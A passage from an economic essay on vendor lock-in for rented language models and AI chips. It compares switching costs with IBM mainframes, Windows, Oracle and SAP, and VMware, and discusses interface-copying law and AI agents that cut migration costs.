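Switching costs are unlikely to be the main reason users stay with a model on OpenRouter, because they have switched in large numbers. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and that none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's models led among programmers until August, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and offered it free for a time. Open models' share of tokens fell over the same months, to 25% by December. Some of this change came from new traffic,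 but usage would probably have shifted more slowly if most customers had been locked in.

Nagle and Yue calculate that choosing an open model wherever one was both better and cheaper would have saved users $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The calculation assumes that other buyers behave like OpenRouter's and that only price and test scores matter. The figure is better read as a rough value for everything else that customers care about or overlook, including switching costs, than as an estimate of the cost of lock-in.

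### Few companies leave, but many add a vendor

Larger companies seem to change vendors less often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a vendor they already used. The 11% is still far higher than the switching rate the CMA found among British cloud customers.

Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's share of what companies spent on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Both sets of figures can be true because spending grew so fast. If total spending tripled from $100 to $300, for example, OpenAI's revenue would rise from $50 to $81 even with its share down to 27%. If it kept all of its original $50, it would have won only $31 of the $200 in new spending, or about 16%.

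Lock-in would produce a gap that large between old and new spending. The same gap would appear if OpenAI had the best models in 2023 and companies left their working applications alone because they had little to gain from a change. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether those companies would choose OpenAI again for the same applications.

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure using more than one model in the same month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms sent more than 90% of their traffic to one model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. The models on Azure were also mainly OpenAI's, so a firm that used two may still have depended on OpenAI alone.

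### Whether a company with several models can replace any of them

A company that uses Claude for programming, Gemini for summarising documents and GPT for answering customers may have no tested substitute for any of them. If each vendor had the 0.5% failure rate from the earlier gateway example, some part of the company's work would stop about three times as often as it would with a single vendor, but each failure would affect less of the company.

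A company is better protected if it uses two models for the same task, but the second needs spare capacity. If the first model handles 90% of requests and the second 10%, the second has to handle ten times its normal load when the first fails.

The number of tasks for which a second model has passed the company's tests and has enough capacity reserved is a better measure of independence than the number of vendors. A company with two vendors and such a substitute for every task is less locked in than one with five vendors and no substitutes.

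### A test for one company

A company can learn more about its own position from a test than from any of these studies. The company with the document service could take 200 recent questions, spend a day or two adjusting its prompt for a rival model, and ask staff to compare both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If staff find the current model's answers better by enough to justify its price, the company is staying by preference.

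Suppose a company's staff rate both vendors' answers equally and the rival is cheaper. If moving would cost more than it would save, the company is locked in. Otherwise it is free to leave and stays only out of inertia.

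## How deep learning compares with mainframes, Windows, databases and virtualisation

The data on language models cover about three years, which is too short to tell whether customers who have stayed so far will eventually leave. Older kinds of computing have much longer records, in some cases more than sixty years.

### IBM's System/360 and the machines that imitated it

Before 1964, a company that bought a new computer usually had to rewrite its programs. According to IBM's own history, it spent $5 billion over four years on the System/360, which replaced its five incompatible product lines with one family of mainframes. A customer could start with a small model and later buy one up to fifty times as powerful without rewriting its programs.

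This compatibility helped customers but also tied them to IBM, because if they left they would have to rewrite every program they had written for the 360. By 1989, machines descended from the 360 brought in more than half of IBM's revenue.

Compatibility also helped rivals enter IBM's market. IBM's specifications were clear enough for other firms to build equipment that plugged into its computers. ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers* reports that rival tape drives performed as well as IBM's and cost 25% to 50% less. Gene Amdahl, the 360's lead architect, left in 1970 and founded a company that built whole computers to run IBM's software. IBM had meant to replace the 360 with a different design, but according to a history from the University of Auckland, the 360's success forced IBM to stay compatible with it. This gave Amdahl a stable design to copy.

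The Australian Computer Society (ACS) calls Amdahl the most successful of these imitators and notes that none survived beyond the 1990s. By then many customers were putting new work on smaller, cheaper machines. IBM is now the only maker of new mainframes, according to the High Court's judgment in *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors* (2025), so its remaining customers have less choice than they had in 1980.

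### How much an existing supplier gained

Customers may have stayed with IBM because leaving was expensive or because they liked its machines. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, examined mainframe purchases by US federal offices between 1972 and 1983. The sample contained 559 to 613 purchases, depending on how Greenstein classified two makers that had left the industry. Each office had previously owned systems from at most one vendor.

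A statistical model estimated the probability that an office would choose each of the five largest vendors, based on the size and purpose of the new system, the branch of government, and what the office already owned. Offices usually bought again from the same vendor, but IBM kept unexpectedly few of its customers. At offices with a single vendor, about 56% of IBM's customers bought from it again, compared with 84% of Honeywell's and 73% of Univac's. In private industry, about 90% of IBM's customers stayed.

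Greenstein found that incompatibility between IBM's own machines explained this better than officials' hostility to IBM, which many people in government blamed. More than 40% of the purchases by IBM's existing customers came from offices that still had its 1400 series, which predated the 360 and was not properly compatible with it.

| What the office already owned | Effect on the odds of choosing that vendor again over any one rival |
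|---|---|
| A system from one of the other four vendors | About 17 times higher |
| An IBM 360 or its successor, the 370 | About 7 times higher |
| Only an older IBM system | No clear advantage |

These ratios are calculated from the study's coefficients and leave out the age and size of the old installation. Including those factors narrows the gap between the first two rows. Greenstein interprets the results to mean that a 360 or 370 helped IBM about as much as an existing system helped its rivals.

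The study cannot fully separate switching costs from satisfaction, since an office that liked its 370 would also have bought another. But loyalty to IBM does not easily explain the contrast between its old and new customers. The amount of equipment an office owned made little difference, which suggests that most of the switching cost was fixed, such as the cost of retraining staff and setting up a new operating system. Greenstein's 1993 article reaches the same conclusion about compatibility.

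Federal offices also disagreed about whether to count the cost of conversion when they compared bids. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) analyses the trade-off. Suppose two vendors can each supply a system for $100,000, and switching from the incumbent to its rival costs the buyer $20,000. If the buyer counts the switching cost, the incumbent can bid almost $120,000 and still win. If the buyer promises to ignore it, both vendors have to bid about $100,000. The buyer then pays $100,000 if the incumbent wins and $120,000, including the switch, if the rival does. But the promise can also make the buyer pay more. If the rival can supply the system for $95,000, it wins with a bid just under $100,000, and the buyer pays about $120,000 in all. Had the buyer counted the switching cost, the incumbent would have won with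 a bid just under $115,000.

### Windows and its 70,000 applications

Microsoft's hold on personal computers depended on programs that other companies wrote. The trial court in the US government's case against Microsoft called this the "applications barrier to entry". According to its 1999 findings, published by the Justice Department (2006), people bought Windows because it ran more than 70,000 applications, and developers wrote for Windows first because most people had it. A developer might have gained from a successful rival system, but few wanted to write for one before others did.

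IBM tried to compete with Windows by releasing OS/2 Warp in 1994. It spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers and to copy part of the Windows interface, the set of functions that applications call. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 applications and 10% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers. IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. Copying the interface had failed because Windows contained thousands of functions and Microsoft kept adding more.

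The barrier let Microsoft charge more. The court found that Microsoft charged $89 for the Windows 98 upgrade because an internal study predicted this price would bring in the most revenue. The court saw no reason to think $49 would have been unprofitable.

The Cato Institute's *Microsoft’s Applications Barrier to Entry* disputes the court's reliance on the figure of 70,000 Windows programs. It argues that nobody uses that many, and that a rival might have satisfied most people with a few hundred good ones. The court answered that buyers also want programs they may need later, and expect new versions promptly. Apple's 12,000 applications were not enough to make its computers a substitute for most Windows users, which supports the court, although Apple's computers also differed in price.

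Software that ran on top of several operating systems weakened the barrier. Microsoft feared the Netscape browser and the Java programming language for this reason, even though together they offered fewer than 1,000 functions, compared with nearly 10,000 in Windows 98. Web applications such as Google Workspace later did much of what Microsoft had feared.

PyTorch has a similar effect on chips. Developers who write for PyTorch need not write for CUDA, so a rival chip maker has to support PyTorch's operations instead of every CUDA program. TorchTPU needed only about 450 operations to run thousands of popular models. That is clearly a smaller target than Windows, although a PyTorch operation and a Windows function are different kinds of things. A few AI laboratories and cloud companies also buy a large share of all AI chips, so a rival can get started by winning two or three of them as customers,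 whereas IBM would have had to win over thousands of developers and millions of users.

### Oracle databases and SAP business software

A database from Oracle or an accounting and stock-control system from SAP becomes harder to replace as a company adapts it. Programmers write procedures in Oracle's own language, PL/SQL, and other programs come to depend on them. With SAP, a company also changes how its staff order goods, pay suppliers and close the books. A replacement has to reproduce all this without interrupting the business.

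The vendors earn a steady income from these customers. Oracle's standard annual support fee is 22% of what the customer paid for the licence, so ten years of support costs more than twice as much as the licence, even if the fee never rises. Companies such as Rimini Street sell cheaper support for the same software, so customers can reduce the bill without migrating.

Amazon has shown that a customer can leave Oracle. In October 2019 it announced that its consumer business had switched off its last Oracle database, after moving 75 petabytes of data from nearly 7,500 databases to its own cloud services. The work took several years and involved more than 100 teams. Amazon said it had cut its database costs by over 60%. Few other customers have that many engineers or a database service of their own to move to.

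SAP is now pushing its own customers to change systems by planning to end normal support for the older one, ECC, at the end of 2027, with paid extensions after that. The successor, S/4HANA, uses a different database design, so customers have to revise and retest much of their custom code even if they stay with SAP. Like users of IBM's 1400 series, they have more reason than usual to consider rivals. But SAP has given them more than a decade to prepare, and their staff still work in ways that suit its products.

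### VMware after Broadcom bought it

VMware's software lets one physical computer run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Large companies run thousands of them. The virtual machines are fairly easy to convert to another vendor's format, but much of the lock-in comes from the backup, disaster recovery, networking and security products that work with VMware, and from staff who know them all.

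Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023. It soon stopped selling perpetual licences, which customers pay for once, and sold subscriptions to large bundles instead. Some bills rose steeply. In a 2024 lawsuit, AT&T said Broadcom had proposed an increase of 1,050%. The two companies later settled, so AT&T may not have paid that much.

*VMware users weigh alternatives as licensing costs rise* (Veloso, 2026) reports a survey of 269 people at organisations that use VMware. Of these, 90% were considering alternatives because of higher costs, and 40% named operational complexity as an obstacle. Rimini Street, which sells support to VMware customers, published the survey, and considering alternatives does not commit an organisation to leaving. Firms that sell VMware have an interest in keeping customers on it. In *VMware Price Hike Fears Are ‘Settling Down’ In AI Era* (Haranas, 2026), an executive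 at one of these firms says that customers who move to cheaper rivals get "one-fifth of the features".

The research firm Gartner has estimated that a company with more than 2,000 virtual machines needs 18 to 48 months to leave its virtualisation vendor, and that outside help costs $300 to $3,000 per machine. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and its annual bill rises from $200,000 to $600,000. If a rival charges the old price, switching saves $400,000 a year, and outside help costs between $300,000 and $3 million. The savings cover that cost in nine months at the low estimate and seven and a half years at the high one, so two companies with the same bill could reasonably make opposite decisions.

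Broadcom seems to have raised VMware's prices too far for some customers. *VMware Has a New Plan to Win Customers Back* (Between the Clouds Newsletter, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Broadcom was bringing back simpler licensing. *VMware Must Earn the Renewal* (Frontier, 2026) describes the new vSphere Express as a smaller option for customers who want to stay. VMware's case shows the risk of relying on a vendor's restraint, because its owner changed in 2023 even though the product hardly did. OpenRouter's customers could face something similar under Stripe.

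### Whether markets get stuck with worse technology

In all four cases, some customers paid more than they would have if leaving had been free. Economists have also debated the larger claim that a whole market can stay with an inferior technology because everyone else uses it.

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, when neighbouring type bars tended to jam. Typists learned it, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and the layout outlasted the jamming problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

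Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this could happen. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them value technology A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. Someone who prefers B will choose A if

6 + n(A) > 10 + n(B),

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already bought each. Once A leads by five buyers, everyone who arrives later chooses A. A lead that large for one technology or the other is certain to occur eventually, and chance decides which one gets it. If B would have improved faster with use, the market may be stuck with the worse choice.

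In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence on keyboards and found that the Navy had measured the two groups of typists differently, in favour of the Dvorak layout. They also found that Dvorak himself was then serving as a Navy expert on this kind of study. In a 1956 government trial, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who also received extra training. Later studies of hand movements gave Dvorak an advantage of only a few per cent.

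Twenty typists are too few to prove that the layouts are equal, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on the ten-day figure. Without that figure, the keyboard is a poor example of a costly mistake. Arthur's proof that such a mistake is possible does not depend on keyboards, but it does assume, among other things, that nobody owns either technology. The owner of a better product can pay early users to adopt it, because it will profit from later ones.

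In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations called lock-in. In the first, history determined which technology won, but the result is as good as any other. In the second, people regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better result was known, achievable and worth the cost of reaching it, but the market did not reach it. Only the third is a failure that someone could have corrected, and they argued that convincing examples of it were rare.

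### Applying the test to CUDA

CUDA owes some of its success to its early start. Nvidia released it in 2007, years before deep learning became a large business. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet, which convinced many researchers that deep learning worked, ran on two Nvidia graphics cards. But Nvidia had paid for CUDA's development all that time, so its lead came from investment as well as luck.

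A critic who puts CUDA in the third group has to name a better alternative that buyers failed to adopt. SemiAnalysis's tests found no rival chip that beat Nvidia's throughout, and some customers large enough to recover the cost of moving, such as Anthropic, have moved. A small firm is locked in if porting would cost more than it saved, but it is not making a mistake by staying.

Switching is harder when customers would gain only by moving together. Suppose 100 firms would each save $100,000 by running the same model on another chip, and a port costs $500,000. No firm will pay for the port alone, although sharing one would save them $10 million in total. Arthur's model predicts this kind of failure. The owner of the rival chip has a reason to pay for the port, as Google did for TorchTPU. AMD has gone further and paid a customer. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million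 AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI gains that right in stages, as it installs AMD chips and AMD meets other targets.

The evidence therefore fits the first group better than the third, with many individual customers locked in. Customers can still pay too much, because a vendor with the best technology can charge a high premium for it.

### The law on copying an interface

A rival can reduce switching costs by making a product that works with customers' existing programs. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether copyright law prevents this. Google wanted Java programmers to be able to write for its Android phones without learning new commands, so it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, which gives the names and structure of Java's functions. It wrote its own code to carry out those functions. Oracle, which owned Java, sued.

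The court ruled by six votes to two that Google's copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The copied lines were closely tied to ideas that copyright does not protect, they made up only 0.4% of the Java interface's code, and Google had used them to build something new for smartphones. The court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the lines.

AMD's HIP resembles Android in that it follows the names and structure of CUDA's functions but implements them with its own code. The ruling in Google v. Oracle helps AMD but does not guarantee the same result. Android put Java's commands on a new kind of device, whereas HIP competes with CUDA for the same work, and a court might give that difference some weight.

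The ruling also does not cover contracts or patents. Nvidia's licence for its CUDA toolkit forbids customers to reverse-engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for other makers' chips. The ban affects programs such as ZLUDA, which runs finished CUDA applications on AMD hardware, more than tools that translate a customer's own source code. AMD funded part of ZLUDA's development, but in 2024 it asked the developer to withdraw the code it had funded.

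A British case shows how much a licence can matter. LzLabs, a Swiss company, developed software to run unmodified IBM mainframe applications on ordinary servers. This required translating the machine instructions, replacing the IBM services that the applications called, and converting the customer's data. To help with the work, its subsidiary Winsopia bought an IBM mainframe and obtained a licence for IBM's software. The companies used "clean room" rules to keep IBM's material away from the developers. According to 11 South Square's *IBM UK Ltd v LzLabs GmbH*, the High Court found in 2025 that Winsopia had still reverse-engineered IBM's software in breach of its licence, and that the European rules allowing people to study a program or make it compatible did not protect it. Solicitors Journal's *LZLabs v IBM* reports that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

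European law otherwise leaves developers fairly free to imitate existing programs. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright does not protect what a program does or the programming language it uses. A developer who wants to copy an interface is therefore safest working from public documents, without signing a licence that restricts the work.

Copying the format of a model's API carries less legal risk than copying CUDA, because the format is short and vendors publish it for anyone to use. But *Google v. Oracle* does not settle whether a company may train a model on a rival model's answers to imitate its behaviour. The rival's terms may forbid this even if copyright law allows it.

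### The cases side by side

The entries below are approximate, and "close rivals" is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | What is tied | Length of a migration | How often the vendor forces a change | Price trend | Close rivals today | Who can make a compatible product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframes | Decades of programs and data | Often years | Rarely since 1964 | Long above the price of compatible equipment | None for new mainframes | Few, and IBM's licences restrict them |
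| Windows | Applications and habits | Months to years | About once a decade, though most old programs still run | High while the barrier held | Two or three | Open-source projects, for many programs |
| Oracle and SAP | Custom code and working routines | Often years | Once in ten to twenty years | Annual support fees that tend to rise | Several | Some database makers, in part |
| VMware | Virtual machines and the tools around them | 18 to 48 months for a large user | Rarely for technical reasons, but new licence terms from 2023 | Up sharply since 2023 | Several | Rivals can import the machines but not every tool |
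| CUDA | Kernels, libraries and skills | Days to many months | Seldom, since new chips run most old code | Down for the same work, though each chip costs more | AMD, Google and Amazon | AMD, for much source code |
| A rented language model | Prompts, tuned versions and stored state | Days to months | Every year or two | Down for the same quality | Several laboratories | Anyone for the request format, nobody for exact behaviour |

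CUDA looks most like Windows, because both rely on work by outside developers. A rented model has no close match among the older technologies. Switching from one rented model to another is usually quicker than switching between those technologies, and there are more competing vendors, but the customer has to retest its application far more often.

### Models are replaced every year or two

Frequent replacement limits how much a customer can build on one product. Suppose a company does $100,000 of vendor-specific work a year. If that work stays useful for 20 years, as it might with a database, the company eventually has $2 million of it to replace if it switches vendors. If the work lasts only 18 months, the total never exceeds $150,000.

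Greenstein's results suggest that a vendor also loses much of its advantage when it breaks compatibility. Yet far more of the enterprise teams in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* moved to a newer model from the same vendor than changed providers. A new model usually accepts the same requests and comes under the same contract, so the break is much smaller than the one between IBM's 1400 series and the 360. Many teams presumably also thought their vendor's new model was good enough.

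The $150,000 covers only work that loses its value when the model is replaced. An agent's memory, its connections to other software and the staff's habits can outlast the model. If vendors persuade customers to keep more of their work in agent services, such a service could become as hard to leave as a business system, even though its underlying model changes every year. Replacing models frequently also doesn't reduce a customer's dependence on CUDA or a cloud contract.

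### AI agents do more of the migration work

Coding agents can also make it easier to leave older software. In 2024 Amazon used an AI assistant to upgrade tens of thousands of its programs to a newer version of Java, and reported that the developer time for a typical upgrade fell from 50 days to a few hours. Upgrading is much easier than changing vendors, since most of the old code still works. But in 2025 Amazon also began selling AWS Transform, whose agents help customers move mainframe programs, VMware machines and Windows applications to its cloud. Customers who use it may become tied to Amazon instead of their old vendor.

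Agents may also make compatible products less necessary. LzLabs tried to run old mainframe programs unchanged because rewriting them was expensive. If an agent can rewrite them cheaply, a company that owns its source code can leave the mainframe without needing a product that imitates IBM's software, although it still has to respect its licences. This will not help with programs whose source code the company has lost.

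The savings are large for code and smaller for everything else. Suppose leaving a database costs $10 million: $4 million to rewrite programs, $3 million to test them, $1 million to move data, and $2 million to train staff and run both systems. If agents cut the cost of rewriting by 80% and of testing by a third, the total falls to $5.8 million. If a rival database would save the company $2.5 million a year for three years, those savings are worth about $6.2 million today at a discount rate of 10%. The company should therefore switch at the new cost of $5.8 million, but not at the original $10 million.

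Testing will probably remain expensive. Wrong numbers like those in the agents' JAX rewrites would be serious in a payroll system. Old business software also contains rules that nobody documented, so there may be no complete test for an agent to pass.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues on theoretical grounds that companies will continue to buy most of their regulated and critical systems. Development accounts for less of a program's lifetime cost than operation and maintenance, which are usually estimated at 60% to 80%. Vendors can use the same coding agents as their customers to improve their products, and can add AI features that learn how a customer works, which would make leaving harder again. Agents have clearly lowered the cost of rewriting code, but a customer of Oracle or SAP will gain most if it moves, or credibly threatens to, before such features tie it more closely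 to the vendor.
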